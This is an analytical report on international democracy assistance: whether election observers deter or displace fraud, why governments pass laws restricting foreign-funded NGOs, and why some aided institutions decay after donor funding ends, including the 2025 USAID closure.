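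In the first round, President Robert Kocharyan received about 48 percent of the vote at polling stations that observers visited and 54 percent at the others, a gap of nearly 6 points. The gap in the second round was a little over 2 points. Officials or party workers probably added votes for him less often when foreign observers might walk in. This is a large effect for brief visits, but it did not change the winner, and the OSCE still judged that the election fell short of international standards.

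The gap may overstate how much fraud the observers prevented. The lists were not strictly random, and observers may have found it easier to reach places where the president was less popular, although Hyde checked for this and found little sign of it. The gap would also overstate their effect if Kocharyan's supporters moved their extra ballots to unvisited stations.

In a later study, Hyde assigned observers at random during Indonesia's 2004 presidential election, which most people considered democratic. The observers still affected the incumbent's vote. Observers can therefore change how officials run a polling station even where there is little fraud to prevent, so a difference in votes between observed and unobserved polling stations does not always measure cheating.

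### Where the cheating went in Ghana

*Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* (Nahomi Ichino and Matthias Schündeln, 2012) reports a randomised trial designed to detect whether observers push irregularities to other places. It covered Ghana's voter registration in August 2008, when party agents were thought to be bringing in people who were too young or lived elsewhere. A coalition of Ghanaian civil society groups provided the observers.

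Invented numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each have 60 improper registrations without observers. If an observer goes to area A, party agents give up on 15 of A's registrations and move another 25 to area B.

| Improper registrations | Area A | Area B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No observers | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Observer in area A | 20 | 85 | 105 |

Comparing A with B would suggest that the observer prevented 65 improper registrations, but the true number is 15. To find it, researchers also need to study places where no area has an observer.

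Ichino and Schündeln therefore randomised twice, first choosing which constituencies would have observers and then which areas within them would be observed. In constituencies with observers, the register grew about one-sixth less in observed areas than in unobserved ones. But it grew more than it otherwise would have in unobserved areas close to observed ones, which suggests that agents had moved some registrations there. The register still grew less overall in constituencies with observers than in those without, so observers prevented some irregularities, though others moved elsewhere.

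The trial measured growth in the register rather than proven fraud, and an observer might also have slowed genuine registrations. But that doesn't easily explain the movement to nearby areas, since honest citizens had little reason to travel to avoid an observer.

A second randomised study, by Joseph Asunka, Sarah Brierley and colleagues, covered polling stations in Ghana's 2012 election. Observers reduced fraud and violence at the stations they monitored. Where one party dominated, activists used their local networks to move fraud to unobserved stations. In competitive areas they moved violence instead, which takes less organisation. A monitoring programme might therefore need many more observers in a party's stronghold than elsewhere.

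Cheaper monitoring can work too. In Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election, Michael Callen and James Long studied 471 polling centres and sent letters to about half of them, chosen at random, saying that researchers would photograph the results sheets and compare them with the official totals. At these centres, theft of election materials fell by about 60 percent, and votes for candidates connected to election officials fell by about 25 percent. The election still went badly overall. Kenya later achieved something similar to the monitoring result nationwide by publishing its result forms.

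### How governments adapted

A government that cannot safely stuff ballot boxes can manipulate the election earlier by disqualifying an opponent, filling the courts and election commission with supporters, or shutting down a television station. Short-term observers see little of this. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD), the UK's democracy foundation, warns in *Global Election Support Centre* (2021) that governments and others now manipulate many elections long before polling day.

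In *Can International Election Monitoring Harm Governance?* (2012), Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno argue that even good observers can harm governance. In 144 countries from 1990 to 2007, monitoring by reputable organisations was followed, on average, by declines in the rule of law, the quality of administration and media freedom. They argue that leaders replace crude fraud with methods that do longer-lasting damage, such as taking control of courts, which they keep after the election.

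Observers tend to go to countries where people expect trouble, and governance might have declined there anyway. Simpser and Donno tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, as the USAID studies did, but their corrections are just as open to doubt. The Armenian and Ghanaian findings are more secure. The theory does fit Uberti and Jackson's finding that polling-day irregularities responded most to aid, because outsiders can see those irregularities most easily.

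Governments can also choose who observes their elections. By the 1990s, refusing observers had come to look like an admission of guilt, so even leaders who meant to cheat began to invite them. Some then invited friendlier observers as well. In Ukraine's presidential run-off of November 2004, observers from the Commonwealth of Independent States, a Russian-led group of former Soviet countries, called the vote legitimate, while the OSCE reported serious violations. Ukraine's Supreme Court annulled the result, and the opposition candidate won the repeat vote.

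Azerbaijan's 2013 presidential election shows how conflicting verdicts from observers confuse the public. The OSCE's specialist election office rated the count bad or very bad at 58 percent of the polling stations where it watched the counting. Visiting delegations from the European Parliament and the Council of Europe's assembly, mostly politicians staying a few days, praised the conduct of the vote. If a government can show a foreign dignitary's approval on television news, it doesn't need to convince people that the critics are wrong.

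Finally, a government can present observers' cautious verdict as an endorsement. Cambodia's 1998 election came a year after Prime Minister Hun Sen seized sole power in a violent struggle, and the opposition had campaigned under threat. A joint group of international observers issued a broadly favourable statement before officials had finished the count or dealt with complaints. Hun Sen could then present his victory as internationally accepted. In Kenya in 2017, prominent foreign observers praised the voting and urged the opposition to take its complaints to court. Many Kenyans heard this as approval of the whole election, and the annulment three weeks later embarrassed the missions.

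### When observers soften their reports

Some of the mildness comes from the observers. *D-Minus Elections* (Kelley, 2009) examined why international missions sometimes endorse elections that their own reports show to be badly flawed. Missions tended to be more lenient when there had been violence before the vote, apparently because they feared provoking more. They also gave credit for progress, so a poor election could pass if the previous one had been worse. Intergovernmental organisations were more reluctant to criticise than independent groups, and missions were gentler with countries that mattered to their members or funders. They condemned open cheating on polling day more readily than unfair laws or a biased commission.

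ICAI's reviewers found a similar reluctance among the people giving aid. Heads of UN country offices were unwilling to deliver hard messages when a government threatened an electoral commission's independence, because they had to stay on good terms with that government. An organisation that reports on a commission it also supports has a further reason to soften its criticism.

Lenient observer reports also affect the evidence on election aid. ICAI rated the quality of each British-supported election by combining reports from at least three observer organisations. This protects against one lenient mission, but not against several softening their reports because they fear the same violence.

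Defenders of observation reply that caution can save lives. Ursula Daxecker found that in Africa, fraudulent elections were more likely to be followed by violence when international observers were present, probably because they made the fraud harder to deny. Defenders also say that journalists and governments quote a mission's first statement and ignore the detailed, often more critical report that follows weeks later. In Kenya, several missions praised the voting while noting that the count was unfinished, and a sample count by Kenyan observers was consistent with the announced result. The court annulled the election because of how the commission had handled the results, which observers at polling stations could not have seen.

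Kelley concludes in *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) that observers can improve elections, mainly where domestic politics already favours reform or foreign governments have influence and use it, and she does not recommend giving up on them. Hyde and Nikolay Marinov also found that critical reports made protest more likely after a fraudulent election, so honest reports can help citizens respond to fraud.

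The risk of violence is a good reason to choose words and timing carefully, but a weak reason to change the findings. A false endorsement gives the losers less reason to trust the next mission, and they may be the people it most needs to persuade to use the courts. In 2005, more than twenty organisations signed a declaration of principles at the United Nations, committing them to be impartial, be open about their funding and publish their findings. The declaration has no enforcement mechanism, and a mission friendly to the government can decline to sign. Missions that publish their criteria before the vote, and report separately on the campaign, the voting and the count, make it harder for a government to present praise for an orderly polling day as approval of the whole election.

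## When did outside support provoke resistance?

Governments resisted most openly when foreign money reached groups that could affect who held power, and they usually responded by passing a law. Support that went through the government rarely prompted legislation, though officials could still stall or underfund a body they did not want.

### How the backlash began

In January 2006 President Vladimir Putin signed a law requiring every non-governmental organisation in Russia to tell the government about each project in advance. *The Backlash Against Democracy Promotion* (Carothers, 2006) describes the law as part of a wider change, with a growing number of governments expelling or harassing Western groups, or punishing local ones for taking foreign money. Much of this followed the "colour revolutions" in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan, where protesters forced out leaders after disputed elections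 between 2003 and 2005. Politicians from China to Zimbabwe said openly that they wanted to prevent similar revolutions at home.

Their suspicion had some basis. American democracy aid to Serbia reached $50 million in 2000, according to Chaudhry's *The Assault on Civil Society* (2022). Much of it went to Otpor, the student movement that led the campaign against Slobodan Milošević and later trained leaders of Georgia's revolution. The White House then listed the Georgian and Ukrainian revolutions among President Bush's achievements, according to the online security magazine War on the Rocks. Carothers thought Bush's rhetoric had made matters worse, because autocrats could now win public sympathy by claiming to oppose American interference rather than democracy.

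Russia's next law became the model for other countries. Parliament passed it in July 2012, after large protests followed the elections of December 2011 and March 2012. Any NGO that took foreign money and engaged in loosely defined "political activity" had to register as a "foreign agent", a phrase Russians associate with spying, and print the label on everything it published. In September the government also ordered USAID to leave within weeks, accusing it of trying to influence elections. USAID had spent about $2.7 billion in Russia over two decades and had helped fund Golos, the main independent election monitor, which had reported widespread fraud.

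Golos refused to register and in 2013 became the first organisation fined under the law. By 2016 at least 30 groups had closed rather than accept the label, according to Pousadela's (2025) history of these laws for CIVICUS, a worldwide alliance of civil society groups. Parliament later extended the law to the media and to individuals, and since 2022 the authorities have been able to apply it to people who receive no foreign money. In 2025 a court sentenced a co-chair of Golos to five years in prison, and Golos closed.

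### Ethiopia, Egypt, India and Georgia

Ethiopia restricted foreign-funded groups before Russia did. After the opposition made large gains in the 2005 election, the government passed a law in 2009 that treated any group with more than 10 percent of its money from abroad as foreign and barred such groups from working on human rights, governance or conflict resolution. Most Ethiopian rights groups relied almost entirely on foreign aid. Within two years, the number of local NGOs fell by 25 percent and human rights NGOs by 90 percent, according to *Donor Responses to Civil Society Repression*. Some of the surviving groups changed their mission or censored themselves. A new government repealed the law in 2019.

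After Hosni Mubarak fell in February 2011, the United States funded NGOs in Egypt without the government's approval, and Egypt responded with criminal prosecutions. Police raided several NGO offices that December, and in June 2013 a court convicted 43 people, most of them in their absence. They worked for American organisations, including the National Democratic Institute and Freedom House, and for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Stiftung. A retrial acquitted nearly all of them in 2018. The case also hurt groups that were never on trial, because donors sharply cut their funding for Egyptian NGOs to avoid accusations of illegal support (Chaudhry and Heiss, 2021).

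India began restricting foreign funding before most democracy assistance existed. Indira Gandhi's government passed the first Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act in 1976, when a citizens' movement was helping to train opposition parties. Parliament replaced it with a stricter act in 2010 and tightened the new act in 2020. Indian NGOs can no longer pass foreign grants on to one another, must receive the money through a state bank in New Delhi, and may spend only 20 percent of it on administration, down from 50 percent. By Pousadela's count, more than 20,000 organisations had lost permission to receive foreign money by late 2022, and 15,000 more by mid-2024. They included rights groups, but hospitals and schools also lost funds.

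A bill introduced in March 2026 goes further. It would let a designated authority take over assets, though it would also shorten jail terms (Hindustan Times' *FCRA amendments*, 2026). Churches and opposition parties objected, and in August parliament sent the bill to a 31-member joint committee (The New Indian Express' *FCRA Bill referred to JPC amid din in both Houses*, 2026). Critics fear the state could sell the assets and keep the proceeds (Kuruvilla's *FCRA Bill 2026*, 2026).

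Georgia's government withdrew its first foreign agents bill in 2023 after mass protests, then passed a renamed version in May 2024, five months before an election. Groups and media outlets that get at least 20 percent of their funding from abroad must register as serving foreign interests, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). Most of the larger groups refused to register. The law effectively froze Georgia's progress towards joining the European Union. In 2025 parliament added a harsher law with prison terms and required government approval for foreign grants. That August, prosecutors froze the accounts of seven organisations, including the country's best-known election monitor.

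### Which governments passed restrictions

*Defunding Dissent* (Christensen and Weinstein, 2013) found that twenty of the nearly one hundred countries it studied had tightened their rules on foreign funding since 2002. Governments did so when they felt vulnerable at home, though fear of foreign retaliation deterred some.

Dupuy, Ron and Prakash (2016), in *Hands Off My Regime!*, found that 39 of 153 low- and middle-income countries adopted laws restricting foreign funding of NGOs between 1993 and 2012. They used event history analysis to estimate how the chance of adoption varied with a country's circumstances. Where aid was about 2.7 times as large (one log unit higher), the probability of adoption was 6.7 percent higher. Aid combined with a recent competitive election raised it by 11 percent. If these are proportional increases, as the wording suggests, they are small. Only a little over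 1 percent of the countries adopted a law in an average year, so a 6.7 percent increase would add less than 0.1 percentage points.

Chaudhry's study, the broadest, covers every country with at least half a million people from 1990 to 2013. It records ten kinds of restriction on NGOs, as well as attacks on activists that Amnesty International reported. Thirty-eight countries required government approval before an NGO could accept foreign money, and 24 prohibited foreign funding for some or all NGOs. Countries were more likely to restrict funding when their legislative elections were more competitive, and less likely when they were more democratic overall.

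These two findings fit together if the typical restricting government faces real opponents but weak courts and a weak parliament. Gershman and Allen (2006), in *New Threats to Freedom*, had already blamed the backlash on such "hybrid" regimes, although Gershman ran the National Endowment for Democracy (NED), one of the backlash's main targets. Fully closed states need these laws less. Human Rights Watch gives the example of Turkmenistan, which never allowed independent groups to develop.

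### Why a law rather than violence

Chaudhry argues that governments choose between violence and laws according to how soon they expect trouble. Violence can stop a protest quickly, but it may anger the public, expose officials to prosecution and put foreign aid at risk, and soldiers may refuse to carry it out. A law takes months to pass and does nothing to stop a protest already under way, but most citizens see it as ordinary regulation, and foreign governments seldom do more than express disappointment.

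Her data broadly support this. Attacks on activists increased with the number of protests, while funding restrictions increased with electoral competition. In India, state forces attacked human rights workers during the Kashmir insurgency, when the government wanted quick results. It used the foreign funding rules against groups that posed a slower threat. A Russian deputy who sponsored a 2015 law against "undesirable organisations" said it would be a weapon on the wall that never fires. Governments can also combine the two methods, as Egypt did when it raided offices and then prosecuted the staff.

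### Did the aid cause the laws?

Donors' choice of recipients can bias estimates of whether aid provokes resistance, as it can bias estimates of aid's effect on democracy. Donors like to fund civil society where an election is in doubt, and governments there have the most reason to be nervous, so resistance may follow aid without being caused by it. Neither event history analysis nor Chaudhry's models remove this problem. Her models compare countries with one another as well as with their own past, so some of her results may reflect lasting differences between countries such as Ethiopia and Namibia.

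India passed its first law seven years before the United States founded the NED, which is a reason to doubt that democracy aid was necessary for governments to restrict NGOs. Another reason is that governments copied each other. Chaudhry found that countries restricted NGOs more often when their neighbours had done so, and Ethiopia's law drew on a Zimbabwean bill that President Mugabe never signed. In Latin America, many recent restrictions follow Russian or Nicaraguan models, according to WOLA, a research and advocacy group in Washington.

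If foreign money were the main cause of resistance, resistance should have eased after the United States cut its democracy aid. Instead, El Salvador passed a foreign agents law in 2025 that makes organisations label their material as foreign-funded, with exemptions at the interior ministry's discretion (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Peru began requiring prior approval for foreign-funded activities and prohibited groups from using foreign money to sue the state, and Paraguay's new restrictions took effect. Uganda has since adopted a Protection of Sovereignty Bill, according to Sih and Abruzzini in *Foreign agents laws*. Some of these measures were in preparation before the cuts, so this is only a rough test, but aid seems unlikely to be the main cause.

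Aid probably contributes to resistance where a government already fears losing power. Foreign grants can pay for the election monitors and investigative reporters it fears most, and the government can then use the foreign funding as an argument against them.

### Four explanations, tested on the cases

| | Threat to those in power | Grounds to suspect the sponsor | A rival patron | Inconsistent donors |
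|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethiopia, 2009 | Opposition gains in 2005 | Few | China, though Western aid remained large | Aid continued after the law |
| Egypt, 2011–13 | Mubarak's fall | American grants without state approval | Gulf states, after the verdict | American military aid resumed during the trial |
| Russia, 2012 | Protests over elections | American money for an election monitor | Not needed | Little sign |
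| India, 2010–20 | Campaigns against mines and nuclear plants, then a new party with NGO roots | Few | Not needed | Little sign |
| Georgia, 2024–25 | An election in October 2024 | Open Western criticism of the government | Possibly Russia or China | American aid ended after the first law |

Those in power faced a threat in every case, so this is the best-supported explanation. It is also the easiest to find in hindsight, because almost every government has opponents. Chaudhry, for example, links India's 2010 act partly to the rise of the Aam Aadmi Party, which grew out of an NGO and won control of Delhi. But the party was founded in 2012, so its rise can explain only what came later.

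Suspicion of the sponsor's motives is often sincere. An Indian interviewee told Chaudhry that Cold War fears of foreign meddling were not just a pretext. US Secretary of State Colin Powell probably added to such suspicion in 2001 when he called American NGOs "such an important part of our combat team". But the exemptions in laws on foreign-funded NGOs suggest that suspicion was seldom the only reason for them. Hungary's 2017 law exempted religious groups, sports clubs and organisations of national minorities. Israel's 2016 law covered money from foreign governments but not from private foreign donors, and 25 of the 27 organisations it immediately affected were human rights groups critical of policy towards Palestinians. A government worried about foreign influence in general would have had little reason to make these exemptions.

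There is less evidence about whether rival patrons provoke crackdowns. Ukraine is the clearest case. In late 2013 President Viktor Yanukovych dropped an agreement with the EU in favour of closer ties with Russia, and in January 2014 his parliament passed restrictions on foreign-funded groups. Protests forced their repeal within two weeks. But Yanukovych was also facing huge crowds, which may be enough to explain the restrictions. A rival patron more plausibly enables a crackdown, by making the loss of other aid easier to bear, than provokes it. Chaudhry found that countries more dependent on aid put up fewer barriers to foreign funding, and Kyrgyz legislators who voted down a Russian-style bill in 2016 said they needed the aid for health care, schools and farming. Kyrgyzstan passed such a law in 2024.

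Donor inconsistency has a similar effect. Washington released Egypt's military aid in March 2012, while the NGO trial was under way, which showed Egyptian officials that the case would not stop the aid. Since 2025, Washington has given governments stronger signs that it will tolerate action against civil society groups. In his 2026 paper, Carothers describes how Viktor Orbán used American attacks on USAID to justify funding cuts for Hungarian civil society, and how Ilham Aliyev closed aid groups in Azerbaijan when nobody was likely to object. Orbán had been restricting civil society groups since 2017, so the American change emboldened him but did not start the restrictions. He lost power in 2026, and the new government is trying to rebuild Hungary's democratic institutions.

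Russia defended its foreign agent law by citing an American precedent, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The comparison is weak, since the American law requires evidence that a foreign power directs the person, while Russia treated any foreign grant as proof of control. It was still useful to Russia, which extended its own law to the media when the United States made the television network RT register in 2017.

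### How funders and grantees became tamer

Some organisations avoided resistance by choosing work that threatened no one. In *Confront or Conform?* (2013), the political scientist Sarah Bush examined more than 10,000 programmes that the NED had funded since 1985. She called a programme confrontational if the government could see it as a threat to its immediate survival, as with support for independent media. She found that the confrontational share fell from about 80 percent in the 1980s to less than half by 2013. Over the same period, the share of programmes whose effects could be measured numerically, such as with a governance index, rose from about 20 percent to more than half.

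Bush's book *The Taming of Democracy Assistance* attributes the change to NGOs' dependence on donor money and on permission to work in the host country. Donors cannot easily watch a project thousands of miles away, so they reward results they can count. Host governments let in people who train mayors more readily than people who train dissidents. Growing competition among NGOs strengthened both pressures. The share of NED grants going to large organisations working in several countries fell from up to 90 percent in 1985 to about half by 2009, because many smaller groups were applying.

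Many countries became democracies after 1989 and had no dictator left to confront, which explains part of the trend, but Bush found the same shift in countries that had stayed authoritarian. Her classification depends on judgement, and the NED may have described its programmes more cautiously over time to protect the people running them. But the NED had a reputation as the boldest American funder, so the government agencies' programmes were probably even tamer.

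Donors gave less money to countries that restricted NGOs, according to *Are Donors Really Responding?* (Chaudhry and Heiss, 2025), a study of 148 countries from 1981 to 2013. They moved some of the remaining money from sensitive subjects to ones the government could accept. They also sent more of it through domestic NGOs, but not enough to make up for the loss.

The argument for tame programmes is that the alternative may be no programme. An adviser whom the government lets in can train people who will be influential after it falls, whereas bolder work can disappear quickly, as it did for Ethiopia's rights groups. There is also some cross-country evidence for tame programmes. Governance aid, the tamest kind, was the only type that Finkel and colleagues could link to gains in its own area between 2001 and 2014.

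Bush worries that access can become the purpose of a programme. She found no clear evidence that tame programmes lead to democracy, and some help autocrats look better than they are. For example, a ruler can adopt quotas for women in parliament and win praise abroad without giving up any power. Tame programmes aren't guaranteed access either. Schools and hospitals lost their foreign funds under India's rules, and Nicaragua has closed more than 5,600 organisations, about 80 percent of its total, including universities and Catholic institutions.

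A funder can check whether a programme has become tame by asking whether it does anything the government would rather it didn't. Training for auditors passes this test if the auditors can then publish what they find. A programme that still fails after several years has probably kept its access by giving up its purpose. Bush recommended grants of about five years instead of one or two, so that organisations would spend less effort on looking successful in time for the next application.

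### Resistance without a law

Officials can also defeat a project they have formally accepted by leaving posts empty, paying the budget late, withholding data or letting a mandate run out. None of these steps requires a vote, and the statistical studies do not count them. Kenya's election commission went about two and a half years without commissioners. In Uganda, some members of parliament told local officials not to cooperate with the scorecard workshops.

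Guatemala invited outside support and later ended it. Its government asked the United Nations for help against criminal networks inside the state, and a foreign-funded commission began work in 2007 alongside Guatemalan prosecutors. In 2015 their joint investigation of customs fraud forced President Otto Pérez Molina from office. His successor, Jimmy Morales, also came under investigation, and in 2018 he announced that he would not renew the commission's mandate. The commission could not stay without his consent, so he did not need a foreign agents law to remove it. It closed the following year.

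Quiet resistance is hard to identify because it looks like a lack of money or poor organization. Afghanistan's election commission received its money late after 2005 because the previous election had gone over budget, and no one has shown that the government wanted to weaken it. One way to tell the difference is to compare the institution with others under the same government. If the tax office gets its staff and budget on time and the audit office never does, the delay is probably deliberate.

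### Where support met little resistance

Rulers generally welcome aid they control. openDemocracy's *What drives the crackdown on NGOs, and how can it be stopped?*, a plain-language account of research by Dupuy and colleagues, points out that aid passing through government agencies helps leaders pay the bills and earns them credit with citizens. This helps explain why election commissions and parliaments received decades of support in countries whose governments harassed election monitors. It also helped when the recipient's own politicians wanted the support, as with Zambia's parliamentary budget office.

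Such support goes unopposed partly because the government still decides what happens next. In Bangladesh, the election commission kept its foreign trainers while parliament abolished the neutral caretaker governments. Resistance can begin late, when a body first does the work that donors paid for. In Guatemala, the commission was welcome until its cases reached the president.

The countries that passed none of the restrictions in Chaudhry's data between 1990 and 2013 include Argentina, Namibia and the Philippines, but also Chad and Djibouti, which were not democracies. A government without such laws may tolerate its critics, or it may face few organised ones.

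Dependence on aid also restrained governments, though less than donors might hope. Chaudhry found that governments more dependent on aid had fewer barriers to foreign money but not fewer bans on political activity, so a government could keep its foreign-funded clinics and still silence the groups that criticised it. In Nepal, where aid paid for about 40 percent of state spending, officials were careful with international NGOs and harsher with local ones. A government that held back to keep American money has had less reason to do so since 2025.

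## Why did some supported institutions outlast the funding while others decayed?

Supported institutions tended to last when someone in their own country paid their running costs and needed their work. Many of the others decayed even though no one attacked them, because donors had paid for the appearance of a working institution and its staff never learned the job. Most of the evidence comes from case studies and comparisons between aid agencies. The closure of USAID in 2025 was a harsher test because it ended most American support almost everywhere at once.

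### How an institution can look finished and not work

Every public body has to convince ministers, citizens and donors that it deserves its budget. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, argue that it can do this by showing results, such as audits that recover money, or by looking like bodies that work elsewhere, with the same laws, departments and software. The second approach, called isomorphic mimicry, is much easier.

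Mimicry leads to what Pritchett and colleagues call a capability trap. A donor has three or four years and needs something to report, so it pays for things it can see and finish in that time, such as a new law or a computer system. Agency heads learn that these bring the next grant, while an experiment that might fail brings nothing. Their staff learn that it is safe to follow the new procedures on paper and risky to use their own judgement, so nobody gets much practice at the job itself. The agency then receives the full workload of the foreign institution it resembles, fails at much of it, and becomes the subject of another reform of the same kind.

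Mozambique's public finances are their best-documented example. The government rewrote its budget laws and installed an electronic payments system. It did better than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius on a standard international assessment, which gives grades from A to D. But it averaged a B for its rules and documents and a C for what officials did with them. Officials in the spending ministries said nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they lacked.

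Pritchett and colleagues also noted that powerful state-owned companies barely reported their finances. In 2013 and 2014, after their paper appeared, three such companies borrowed about $2 billion with state guarantees, a risk that the good grades had barely reflected. The government hid more than half of this debt from parliament and the International Monetary Fund until 2016.

A foreign mission built a modern courthouse and a jail in Solomon Islands after violence there in the early 2000s. Each cost millions of dollars. The courthouse was used twice in its first year. Magistrates rarely visited, and a backlog of 800 cases kept growing.

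India's schools are a more mixed case. A 1996 survey of rural schools in several states found 48 percent of teachers absent. From 2001 a national programme hired and trained teachers and improved buildings. When the researchers returned in 2008, more children were enrolled and many buildings had improved, but teacher absence was again 48 percent. National tests showed no systematic gains in reading and mathematics. The absence figure was preliminary, and enrolling more children is an achievement, so "mimicry" is too harsh a description of the whole programme.

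Giving a new body more work than it can handle makes the trap harder to escape, because its staff look for ways around the rules and people stop taking the rules seriously. Pritchett and colleagues call this "premature load bearing". Afghanistan's election commission faced it in 2018, when it had a few weeks to introduce fingerprint devices across the country.

### How slowly states improve

To show how common the trap is, Pritchett and colleagues calculated how long weak states would need to catch up with Singapore if they kept improving at their average pace since independence:

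years needed = (Singapore's score − country's score) ÷ (country's score − lowest score) × years since independence

On a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore), Myanmar scored 2.5 for government effectiveness in 2008, sixty years after independence. It had gained 1.5 points in that time, and at that rate it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's score. Across three measures, the fifteen weakest countries would need 672 years on average.

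These numbers should not be taken literally, because the formula assumes that every country started from nothing and improved in a straight line. It also makes countries that became independent early look slower. Haiti's average is 1,768 years and Myanmar's is 517, but Haiti became independent in 1804 and Myanmar in 1948. If Haiti had also become independent in 1948, its scores would give about 520 years.

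Their other calculation is more reliable because it follows the same countries over time. It uses expert ratings of bureaucratic quality and corruption from 1985 to 2009, and the median country did not improve on either. The ratings have only a few steps, so they may miss small gains. Devpolicy's *Isomorphic mimicry* (2011), which reviews an earlier paper by the same team, lists the point that governance rarely improves quickly as one of that paper's two main contributions. If that is right, a donor with a three-year project can seldom show much real improvement in an institution, which makes new laws and buildings more tempting.

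### Starting from a problem

In *Building State Capability* (2017), Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock propose an alternative called problem-driven iterative adaptation (PDIA). Officials begin with a problem that they and their superiors want to solve, rather than with a model from abroad. They trace its causes, try small fixes, check the results within weeks and adjust. A senior official has to protect them when a fix fails. As fixes work, they bring in more people.

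If results from rural polling stations arrived days late, a conventional project might buy electronic transmission devices because countries with fast results have them. A PDIA team from the election commission would first find out where the result forms were getting stuck. If officials were waiting for transport money, the team could pay it in advance in three districts at the next by-election and see whether the forms arrived sooner. Kenya's commission arrived at its open results system in a similar way, though at great cost and without planning to, after trouble with electronic transmission at two elections.

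Finance ministries in several African countries have tried PDIA through a network of budget officials called CABRI. The published evidence on PDIA is mostly case studies, many by people who developed or teach it. The studies describe officials who came to understand a problem better and sometimes solved it. But the teams usually volunteered, and the studies seldom compare them with similar officials who worked in the ordinary way. The evidence against copying foreign models is therefore stronger than the evidence for PDIA.

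Critics object that PDIA is hard to fund because a donor usually has to tell its parliament or board what it will buy and which numbers will rise, and a PDIA team cannot know the solution in advance. A donor could instead specify the problem and leave the method open, for example by paying for two years of work on late results and checking each quarter how late they were. The agency would have to be willing to defend a budget without a list of activities.

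PDIA is also hard to test. Each team does something different, so evaluators cannot easily define the treatment, and supporters can always blame a failure on poor use of the method. Where many district offices do the same task, researchers could test PDIA by offering support to some at random and measuring the delay in all of them.

I think a more serious difficulty is that the method depends on officials who want the problem solved. A commission chair who benefits from late results, because the delay leaves time to alter them, will not choose lateness as the problem to solve.

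### When discretion did better than targets

In his 2018 book *Navigation by Judgment*, the political scientist Dan Honig studied the related question of how much freedom aid agencies should give their field staff. He compiled data on more than 14,000 projects by nine agencies in 180 countries over forty years. He compared agencies that let field staff make decisions with agencies that ran projects from headquarters, often through targets.

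Agencies that gave field staff more discretion generally coped better as a country became less predictable. A local adviser can see that a minister has lost influence and change plans, while a target set two years earlier stays the same. Discretion also mattered more where success was hard to measure, as in Honig's examples of judicial and civil service reform, than where it was easy to count, as with vaccine deliveries. He did not conclude that discretion is always better. According to Devex's *Why we should trust the implementers, not head office*, he summed up his view as "horses for courses". Targets can work well where a task is easy to count and conditions are stable.

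Pritchett and colleagues make a similar distinction using different evidence. They think countries can safely copy solutions that work everywhere, such as a vaccine, but not services that depend on many separate decisions by people dealing with one another. Most support for parliaments and election commissions is for work of the second kind, which relies on judgement. Yet Bush found that a growing share of NED programmes over the same decades had countable effects.

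In Honig's comparison, agencies mostly rated their own projects, so a high average may reflect generous scoring. The change in each agency's ratings between predictable and unpredictable countries is more informative, but there are only nine agencies, and they differ in more than the freedom they give their staff. Honig therefore added eight case studies that paired American and British aid projects in Liberia and South Africa. Project ratings are also weak evidence of durability, since agencies usually give them around the time a project ends. An adviser with wide discretion may achieve more during her posting without leaving the institution any better able to manage after she goes.

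Agencies prefer targets in large part because legislatures and boards want them to account for their money. Agencies respond with tight controls and projects built around what they can count. In a later brief, *Actually Navigating by Judgement*, Honig stands by this diagnosis but admits he was wrong about how agencies would change. He had expected evidence to persuade them, but found that staff at every level already knew about the problem from experience.

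Contracts add to the difficulty. According to Oxfam's *Book Review*, Honig said at a launch event that a contract has to be fixed and enforceable in court, and that "it's really hard to litigate relationships". He suggested choosing contractors by their track record, or having donor and contractor staff share an office.

### Who pays the ordinary bills

Even a capable institution needs money every year for salaries, electricity and software licences. Donors often prefer to cover costs that end with the project, such as construction and training courses. In Solomon Islands, the mission paid for a courthouse, but the government paid officials only when it had funds.

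Zambia's election commission has a similar gap. The constitution provides for permanent election offices in every province and district, but they do not exist, reportedly for lack of money. According to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Preliminary Statement* (2026), the commission relied on local administrations to run the August 2026 election and recruited more than 81,000 temporary staff for 13,529 polling stations. Most people the mission spoke to still trusted the commission, so a lack of money does not always ruin an institution, but few of the temporary staff will remain to pass on what they learned.

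Donors can also pay officials more than their government does. Suppose a commission employs twenty specialists at $10,000 a year, and a donor doubles the pay of ten of them. Donors use these top-ups because they keep good people in their jobs. When the project ends, the commission would have to raise its wage bill from $200,000 to $300,000 to maintain everyone's pay. If it cannot, the ten are likely to leave for another project. The other ten will have watched colleagues earn twice as much for similar work.

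Donors' own offices often hire the people who leave supported institutions. A donor running one small project gains from hiring the ministry's best accountant, but everyone bears the damage to the ministry. Stephen Knack and Aminur Rahman found in 2007 that bureaucratic quality declined more in countries whose aid was split among many donors. Weak governments may also attract many small projects, which may explain part of the link.

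Having several donors also makes more work for an institution, because each wants its own accounts, meetings and reports. Many donors have set up separate project offices with their own staff. These get things done quickly, but the staff take their skills with them when the offices close. In the Paris Declaration of 2005, donors and recipients agreed to cut the number of these offices by two-thirds by 2010, but they missed the target.

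According to the Global Democracy Coalition, 12 percent of the relevant USAID spending in 2024, or $2.1 billion, went directly to local groups, firms and governments. The other 88 percent went to American contractors, international NGOs and other intermediaries.

### The closure of USAID as a test

Donors usually choose when to leave. They may leave a country because it is doing well or because a project has failed, and either reason makes it hard to tell what their departure caused. In 2025 the United States left almost everywhere at once, for reasons that had little to do with how individual projects were going.

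Between January and July 2025 the US government ended 1,677 awards for democracy, rights, governance and peacebuilding, about 69 percent of the total, according to the coalition's estimate. USAID lost 925 of its 950 awards in these fields. The ended awards were worth about $14 billion in total, but this overstates the yearly loss, because many ran for several years and the government had already committed much of the money. American spending on democracy, rights and governance averaged about $2.2 billion a year from 2020 to 2023. The official lists are also inconsistent, so all of these figures are approximate.

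In two surveys in spring 2025, organisations reported what had happened to them. The coalition's survey included contractors and international groups, while *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society* (2025), from the International Foundation for Electoral Systems (IFES), mostly covered national and local organisations.

| | Global Democracy Coalition | IFES |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that answered | 151 | 125 |
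| American money was at least half of the budget | 47% | 24% |
| Lost about half of the budget or more, among those affected | 44% | 39% |
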